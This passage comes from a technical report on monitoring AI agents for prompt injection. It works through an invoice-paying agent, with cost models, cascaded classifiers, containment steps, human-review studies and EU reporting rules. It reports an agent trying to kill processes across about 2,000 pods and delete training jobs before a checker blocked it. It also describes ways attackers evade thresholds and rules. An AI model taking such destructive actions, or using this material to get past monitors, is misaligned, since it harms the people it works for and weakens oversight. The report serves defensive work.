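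In a simulated military network with 43 attacks in 660,000 sessions, the best available setting caught 72% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.015% of harmless sessions. It reduced the expected cost per session from about 3.3% to 0.9% of the cost of a false alarm. Nearly all the remaining cost came from missed attacks.

### Unknown base rates and attackers who react

The rule needs the probability that a particular item is an attack, and a detector's score is rarely that probability. Developers often train detectors on collections in which about half the items are attacks. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability from one base rate, b, to another, b′. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

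new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose half the emails in a collection are attacks, and a detector correctly gives one email a 99% probability of being an attack. At the invoice company's base rate of 0.01%, the same evidence gives a probability of only 1%. The probability falls to 0.1% if the true base rate is ten times lower, and rises to 9% if it is ten times higher. The threshold for a $5,000 payment was 0.2%, so a tenfold error in the base rate can reverse the decision. Converting the probability this way also assumes that the attacks and the harmless emails are of the same kind in both settings. Many classifiers produce scores that are too extreme to be probabilities, although they may still rank items in roughly the right order. In that case, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by experiment.

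A company can also assume a base rate without noticing when it weights error rates. For its probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Google DeepMind chose thresholds by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Because these weights apply to rates and harmless items vastly outnumber attacks, one missed attack can still count for far more than one false alarm. At the invoice company, one percentage point of the false-positive rate is 1,000 false alarms a day, and one percentage point of the miss rate is a tenth of a missed attack a day. The same weights would therefore treat one missed attack as equal to 1,000 false alarms, or to 10,000 if the base rate were ten times lower.

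Attackers may react to the threshold, but the usual calculation assumes that a firm's settings do not affect what fraudsters do, as *Configuration of Detection Software* points out. In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) compared this method with game theory, which accounts for the attackers' response. Firms usually had lower costs with game theory because the simpler method often made the detector too strict or too lenient. But the simpler method did at least as well when both methods produced similar settings, and game theory required hard-to-estimate details about individual users' gains and losses. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan considered the probability of an attack easier to obtain, though that is doubtful for prompt injection.

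Suppose the invoice company estimates that 1% of payments to changed accounts are attacks. If each review costs $10, it should check such payments when they exceed $1,000. An attacker who discovers the limit can request ten payments of $900. If the company also reviewed a random 10% of smaller payments, it would have a 65% chance of checking at least one of the ten. Adding up recent payments to the same account would detect this more reliably.

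### Cheap checks before expensive ones

If the cheap first stage of a cascade costs c₁ per item, the costly second stage costs c₂, and a share e of items reaches the second stage, then

mean cost per item = c₁ + e × c₂.

When attacks are rare, e, the fraction of actions sent to the second stage, is close to the first stage's false-positive rate. The first stage can therefore raise far too many false alarms to be used alone and still save most of the cost of running the second stage on every action. Auto mode's fast stage, for example, flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, so the slower stage runs on only about one in twelve.

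*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports costs for four designs:

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that examines inputs and outputs together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

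The formula reproduces the reported savings well. In the third design, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The mean compute is then 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, as reported. In the fourth design, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the design should need about an eighth of the compute of the third, which matches the reported result.

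Staging produced only part of the savings. The third design cost 5.4 times less than the second, but a more efficient version of the larger classifier cut the cost threefold by itself. A company that adds a first stage to its present monitor should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the table suggests.

Anthropic had reported a computing overhead of 23% for its early 2025 version. If the older design in the table had about the same overhead, the newest adds a little under 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The lower overhead did not obviously weaken the defence. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design and 2, 5 and 1 in the last three, after different numbers of attempts. The newest design had the lowest rate per attempt, but with so few findings, the last three could be equally strong.

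Google DeepMind similarly found that a probe combined with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If items were of similar length, the formula implies that at most about 2% of the traffic went to Flash.

### When two monitors make the same mistakes

A second stage can also remove false alarms, if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Each monitor has a likelihood ratio, d/f, which measures how much more often it flags an attack than a harmless item. If two monitors make independent errors and both have to flag an item, their ratios multiply:

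odds after both flags = odds before × (d₁/f₁) × (d₂/f₂).

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give an example in which 5% of items are positive. One scorer catches 90% of the positives with a 30% false positive rate, so only 14% of its flags are correct. Adding a judge that catches 85% of positives with a 10% false positive rate raises precision to 57% but lowers the detection rate from 90% to 76.5%.

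The invoice company's detector has a ratio of 82. Suppose it passes the items it flags to a language model that performs as well as Liu's Qwen judge did on AgentDojo, where the judge detected 57.4% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. If the detector's mistakes and the model's are independent, staff will receive about 10 false alarms and 5 true ones a day, a precision of 32%.

But the detector and the judge may not make mistakes independently. A supplier's impatient "transfer the full amount today" may look like an injection to both. Noumi and colleagues represent this with ρ, the share of the detector's mistakes that the judge simply repeats. The judge then wrongly confirms a share ρ + (1 − ρ)f₂ of the detector's false alarms. If ρ is only 10%, the company has 109 false alarms a day instead of 10, and precision falls to 4%. If ρ is 100%, the judge removes no false alarms.

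A company can run two monitors and treat a flag from either as an alarm, but this catches more attacks only if the monitors miss different ones. If each misses 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same attacks, together they still miss 20%, and the company pays for a second monitor that catches no additional attacks.

Noumi and colleagues conclude that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay. They recommend that the second stage come from a different vendor, use different evidence, or be a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. Anthropic's results support using different evidence. A linear probe, which uses the main model's internal activity, agreed with a separate text classifier less often than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one text classifier stopped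 more attacks than combining two text classifiers, although all of them were trained on largely the same data. For payments, the company's supplier register is even better evidence, because it does not depend on how any model interprets the invoice.

### Three designs for the invoice agent

The total yearly cost of a design is the cost of staff, computing and the attacks that still succeed. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

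- The agent reads 100,000 items every day of the year. Ten are malicious and it obeys 2% of them, so without controls 73 attacks succeed each year.
- A successful attack costs $5,000 on average. False payments account for 80% of the losses and harmful emails for 20%.
- Staff spend ten minutes, at a cost of $10, on each alarm or phone call and always reach the right conclusion. Delays to harmless invoices cost nothing.
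- The detector costs $0.00002 per item and the judge $0.002. Both have the error rates above.
- The company sends 5,000 emails a day. A checker that costs $0.01 per email wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones and misses 17% of harmful ones, as auto mode's did on ordinary and overeager coding actions.
- The costs of building and maintaining the controls are left out.

In the "review everything" design, staff examine every item the detector flags. In the two-stage design, they examine only items that both the detector and the judge flag. The "action limits" design does not screen inputs. It applies the supplier-register rule to payments, and staff review every email the checker blocks. The payment rule requires 20 phone calls a day and stops 90% of false payments.

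| Design | Staff | Computing | Remaining losses | Total per year | Pays for itself if an attack costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $0 | $0 | $365,000 | $365,000 | – |
| Review everything | $3,680,000 | $1,000 | $65,000 | $3,745,000 | $61,000 |
| Two-stage, ρ = 10% | $415,000 | $1,000 | $193,000 | $609,000 | $12,000 |
| Two-stage, ρ = 0 | $54,000 | $1,000 | $193,000 | $248,000 | $1,600 |
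| Action limits | $146,000 | $18,000 | $42,000 | $206,000 | $2,500 |

Reviewing everything costs ten times as much as having no controls, although it stops the second-largest share of attacks. The two-stage design saves money only if the judge rarely repeats the detector's mistakes, which the company can't know until it tests the two together on its own documents. Computing adds little to the cost of any design, because a ten-minute review costs as much as 5,000 calls to the judge.

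Action limits are the cheapest choice here, but their advantage depends on the assumptions. If the payment rule stopped only half of false payments, the total cost would rise to about $323,000, which is still less than with no controls. If the company received one malicious item a day instead of ten, the limits would save more than they cost only if an attack cost more than $25,000 on average. A cautious company might keep them even if the average were lower, because a low average can include a small chance of a ruinous theft.

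If the company chooses action limits, it could still use the detector to attach warnings without staff review, for about $730 a year. If the warnings stopped half of the attacks they were attached to, and those attacks were no easier for the other controls to catch, they would prevent about $17,000 of the remaining losses.

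## Alerts, human review and containment

Monitoring limits damage only if the response is fast enough. The invoice company's agent prepares 2,000 payments a day, or about 42 every half hour. If an attacker hijacks the agent and staff take half an hour to open the alert, they may have dozens of payments to trace, so software has to take the first steps in the response.

### From flag to fix

Suppose the agent reads a supplier's email and then tries to pay an account that isn't in the supplier register. The payment service blocks the payment and raises an alert. The times below are reasonable targets, not measurements.

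| Step | What happens | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Pause the session, revoke its credentials, quarantine the email | Software | Seconds |
| Group | Combine alerts that share a text, sender or account number | Software | Seconds |
| Rank | Put the groups with the largest preventable loss first | Software | Seconds |
| Investigate | Find out what the agent read, what it did and where else the text went | Staff | Minutes to hours |
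| Repair | Restore altered records, close the weakness, restart the agent | Staff | Hours to days |

Grouping alerts by source saves staff time. Malicious text on a supplier's website could trigger alerts in 300 sessions, and reviewing them separately at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. But an attacker could hide a serious theft among hundreds of trivial alerts in the same group, so the software should rank each group by its most damaging action.

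The company can rank alerts by multiplying the probability of an attack by the loss that a quick response would avert. A 2% chance of losing a pending $50,000 payment counts as $1,000, while a 90% chance that someone has spoiled a draft worth $50 counts as $45. A payment that the thief has already withdrawn ranks low, however large it was, because a quick response can no longer avert the loss.

### What must not wait for a person

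Four measures should start automatically:

1. The software pauses the session and holds every unfinished action. Pausing is better than ending the session, because staff can inspect the agent's state and resume the task after a false alarm.
2. It revokes the session's credentials, in case a program that the agent started is still using them. This disrupts little if each session has its own short-lived credentials. The software should then try the old ones to confirm that they fail, since Cline's intruder used a token that the company thought it had revoked.
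3. It quarantines the suspicious text, including any copy in the agent's stored memory, by moving it where no agent can read it. Deleting the text would destroy evidence.
4. It undoes changes that have a saved earlier version, such as edits to a draft.

Other steps can wait for human review. A person should decide whether to recall a payment, since a recall may hurt an honest supplier, and when to restart the agent.

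The agent may have started other agents, called subagents, to do part of its task, and these would keep running if the software paused only the first agent. In Claude Code, a checker examines each task before the agent hands it over and can block it. When the subagent returns its results, the checker examines the subagent's actions in case an injection hijacked it while it was running. If this second check flags something, Anthropic chose only to attach a warning to the results. The invoice company could hold the results instead, because a late payment costs it less than a false one.

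An incident inside Anthropic, which involved no attacker, shows that harmful actions may need to be caught within seconds. During a long session, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are units of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person who read an alert five minutes later would have been too late to prevent the losses.

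### The cost of a wrong shutdown

How much the software should stop depends on how likely an attack is. For a possible loss of $5,000, pausing one session for a $10 review is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. If stopping the whole agent for half an hour costs $500, because staff have to make urgent payments by hand, the chance has to be above 10%. If the same text has reached 20 sessions, the possible loss rises to $100,000 and the threshold for stopping the agent falls to 0.5%.

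A flag from the detector is too weak to justify stopping the whole agent. There are about 1,000 false alarms a day, or one every minute and a half, so the agent would almost never run. An attacker could also send obvious injections to keep the agent switched off. Blocked payments and opened decoy files are better triggers for stopping it.

Stopping even a single session is often excessive. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked action. If every block had ended the session, those sessions would have stopped early, some because of false alarms.

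Managers may also hesitate to switch off a system that is clearly malfunctioning. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, a white paper on generative AI in finance, argues that this happens when they have no fallback, because a shutdown is then extremely expensive. He recommends deciding in advance which measurements will trigger a shutdown and keeping an alternative ready. Hiring people after a failure is too slow, so the alternative should handle a small share of the work all the time. If the invoice company's staff prepared 20 of the 2,000 daily payments by hand, they would at least know how to do it when the agent stopped.

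### How well people review

Many safety designs rely on a person to approve risky actions. To test how well this works, Anthropic commissioned a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

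The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones where the company would most need human review.

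Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more common among those who reached 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands at the start, so shorter shifts would not have solved that problem.

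The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better, but real attacks are probably much rarer than one per session, which makes them harder to notice. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people improve after a mistake. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, did not report false alarms for either the testers or auto mode, so readers can't tell how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. These limits are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% shouldn't be taken as the detection rate of a trained security analyst with time to investigate.

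Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Approval rates and alert fatigue

Few users seem to review that carefully. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates are weaker evidence of careless review than they appear, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

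The steps users take to avoid the prompts are more convincing evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed practically any code. 62% of users had either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is alert fatigue, in which people ignore or disable warnings because there are too many.

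Security analysts face a similar stream of mostly false alarms, but they are trained to look for attacks and usually can't switch the alarms off. These figures therefore show that the problem exists among developers, but they don't measure how bad it is in security teams.

People seem to engage more when the question is worth answering. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some may have wanted a different design, so this doesn't prove they would notice an attack in a plan. Still, the invoice company would do better to ask staff "Has this supplier changed its bank account?" once than to ask them to approve 40 separate steps.

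Some actions should have no approval button. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is hard to do by reflex.

### Older research on rare events

Breeden summarises Parasuraman's 1984 review of studies on this kind of work in air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance. People detected less the longer they watched, a pattern called the vigilance decrement. The decline was worse under a high workload and also depended on how noticeable the signals were.

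People also miss more problems when problems are rare, because they expect few and search less thoroughly. Researchers have found this prevalence effect among airport security screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. Making the invoice agent more resistant to injections could therefore make its human reviewers worse at catching successful attacks, because they would see fewer of them.

People also come to trust a system that is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Breeden cites clinicians who accept a computer's suggestions without evaluating them and drivers who stop watching the road. A reviewer who sees "checked by AI: no problem found" next to a payment may well approve it without examining it.

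Breeden proposes having a language model check the AI system's messages and pass only the questionable ones to a person. Staff would first write specific statements that must be true of an acceptable message, because a general question, such as whether the message is ethical, leaves too much to the model's judgment. For the invoice agent, one statement could be "The account number matches the supplier register." Reviewers would then see fewer cases, and a larger share of them would be real problems. Breeden's company sells AI monitoring, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the research on human attention does not depend on his proposal.

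### Turning an attack into a rule and a test

Once staff have confirmed an attack, they can use it to protect later sessions:

1. Within minutes, they block the exact text and its sender, and search other sessions for both. This stops the copies already in circulation, though not reworded ones.
2. Within an hour or so, they replay the saved tool output several times on a copy of the agent. If the copy obeys, they add the case to the tests that every new version must pass.
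3. Within a day, they write variations of the attack and set some aside, so that whoever writes the fix can't tailor it to them.
4. They write a more general rule and run it in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. If it catches the variations and few harmless items, they switch it on.

OpenAI automated much of a similar loop for Atlas but did not publish how long it takes.

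In August, *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can write the rules as well. CAITLYN screens what an agent reads, first with scripts that look for known patterns and then with a language model. When an attack gets past both, a slower part of the system tries to write a new rule. A language model receives a summary of the missed attack and a few similar known ones, and proposes up to three rules. A program tests each rule in isolation. It must match every sample of the attack and flag at most one of five harmless texts. A second model criticises the proposals, and the first tries again, for up to five rounds. A final filter removes rules that are too broad.

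To test this, the team wrote 200 injections of unfamiliar kinds, such as a contact list with one falsified entry. Without new rules, 77% to 80% succeeded against three agents. After CAITLYN added four rules, about 39% succeeded.

That improvement probably overstates how well the rules work on new attacks. CAITLYN wrote the rules from failures on 100 of the 200 cases, and the final test appears to include those 100. A follow-up suggests this overlap, because the team started it from 113 attacks that CAITLYN had blocked, more than the 100 cases it had not learned from.

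In a separate experiment, CAITLYN received nine families of attacks one after another and was tested on cases it had not used to write its rules. Its detection rate on those cases rose from 16% to 30%, while its false-positive rate stayed at 1.6%. When it received all the missed attacks at once, it produced no usable rule, because the attacks were too different for one rule to match. Sorting alerts by type therefore helps with repairing the detector as well as with the reviewers' workload.

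### How fast the rules arrive

Liang and colleagues don't report how long CAITLYN takes to write a rule, but its default settings allow a rough estimate. It waits 60 minutes between runs and makes at most ten a day, so that an attacker can't drive up costs by flooding it with injections. The main experiment took 77 runs and produced 24 rules, of which four passed the final filter. At ten runs a day, this would take about eight days, or two days for each of those four. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since the runs used 2.18 million tokens, which would cost between $2 and $22 at $1 to $10 per million.

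The test on five harmless texts is probably too weak. A rule that wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts would pass it 74% of the time, which may explain why the filter removed so many rules afterwards.

If CAITLYN has detected suspicious behaviour but has no sample of the attack, a new rule first runs in shadow mode. To leave shadow mode, the rule must complete seven days or 50 scans without a false alarm and catch at least one attack. Fifty scans without a false alarm are weak evidence, because the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is still about 6%. The invoice company's agent reads 50 items in less than a minute. A full day without a false alarm would lower the bound to 0.003%, so a busy company can test a rule far more thoroughly than 50 scans allow, in much less than seven days.

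The team also let an attacker read the four rules and make up to five attempts to get around them. Of the 113 blocked attacks, 50 contained text that the attacker could not change without giving up the attack's goal. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the rules. CAITLYN then wrote further rules that caught all 38, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. For the invoice company, that increase would mean 1,600 more false alarms a day, though Liang and colleagues call it minimal. The attacker could also try to get around the new rules.

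CAITLYN lets text through if one of its checks crashes or times out. This keeps a coding agent working, but a payment service should refuse to pay when its check fails. Attackers might submit fake attacks to make the system write rules that block legitimate text. Human experts therefore have to approve each rule before CAITLYN's optional shared library distributes it, which is safer but slower.

### Reporting deadlines in the EU

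The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, days to report a serious incident that may have taken seconds. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the current deadlines, which all run from the moment the provider or the deployer (an organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident.

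| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement of EU law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider has to report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and it can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take measures.

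In 15 days, the invoice agent would prepare 30,000 payments. A report can help the authorities protect other users of the same system, but it comes far too late to contain the attack. Because the reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of the attack, a company with poor monitoring could overlook one for months and still report it on time.

The same article prohibits a provider, until it has informed the authorities, from carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Pausing an agent should not conflict with this rule, but rewriting an instruction might make the attack impossible to reproduce. The provider should therefore save a complete copy of the system before changing it.

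It is less clear when these duties begin to matter. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended law, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. Articles 72 (monitoring after release) and 73 (incident reports) are not among them, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists both as in force since that date.

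The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems will probably have little practical effect. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that providers must write.

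An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk. In that case, a theft from the company would not require a report under Article 73, although a leak of personal data could require one under data-protection law.

### When supplier and deployer each see part of the evidence

The invoice company knows which email arrived, which account the agent tried to pay and what the bank did. Its model supplier may have scores from its own injection probes and may have noticed the same text at other customers. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information needed for monitoring. A developer may not know what customers use its model for unless they tell it. Workshop participants also said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, and whether to report odd model behaviour in the same place as an ordinary security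 flaw.

Whoever controls a containment action should take it. Only the invoice company can pause its agent, revoke the agent's access to the mailbox and phone the bank, so it should do this without waiting for the supplier to confirm an attack. A supplier's full fix can take months, as Microsoft's did for EchoLeak. The supplier is the only one that can retrain the model or update its probes for every customer.

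The amended AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires some of this cooperation for high-risk systems. A provider must agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and components on the information and technical access it needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose AI models. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

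Who receives a report also depends on who developed the model. A company that develops both a model and a high-risk system built on it generally reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. If the invoice company built a high-risk system on a rented model, it would normally be the system's provider and report to a national authority.

The law does not set how quickly the invoice company and its supplier must cooperate, so that is left to their contract. The invoice company should ask for a contact who answers at night, advance notice of changes to the model or its safeguards, and a shared identifier for each request. The two should also agree on what the invoice company may send back, because the malicious email may contain a customer's private data. Someone also has to act on the messages. Khan's private warnings to Cline had no effect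 for 39 days.
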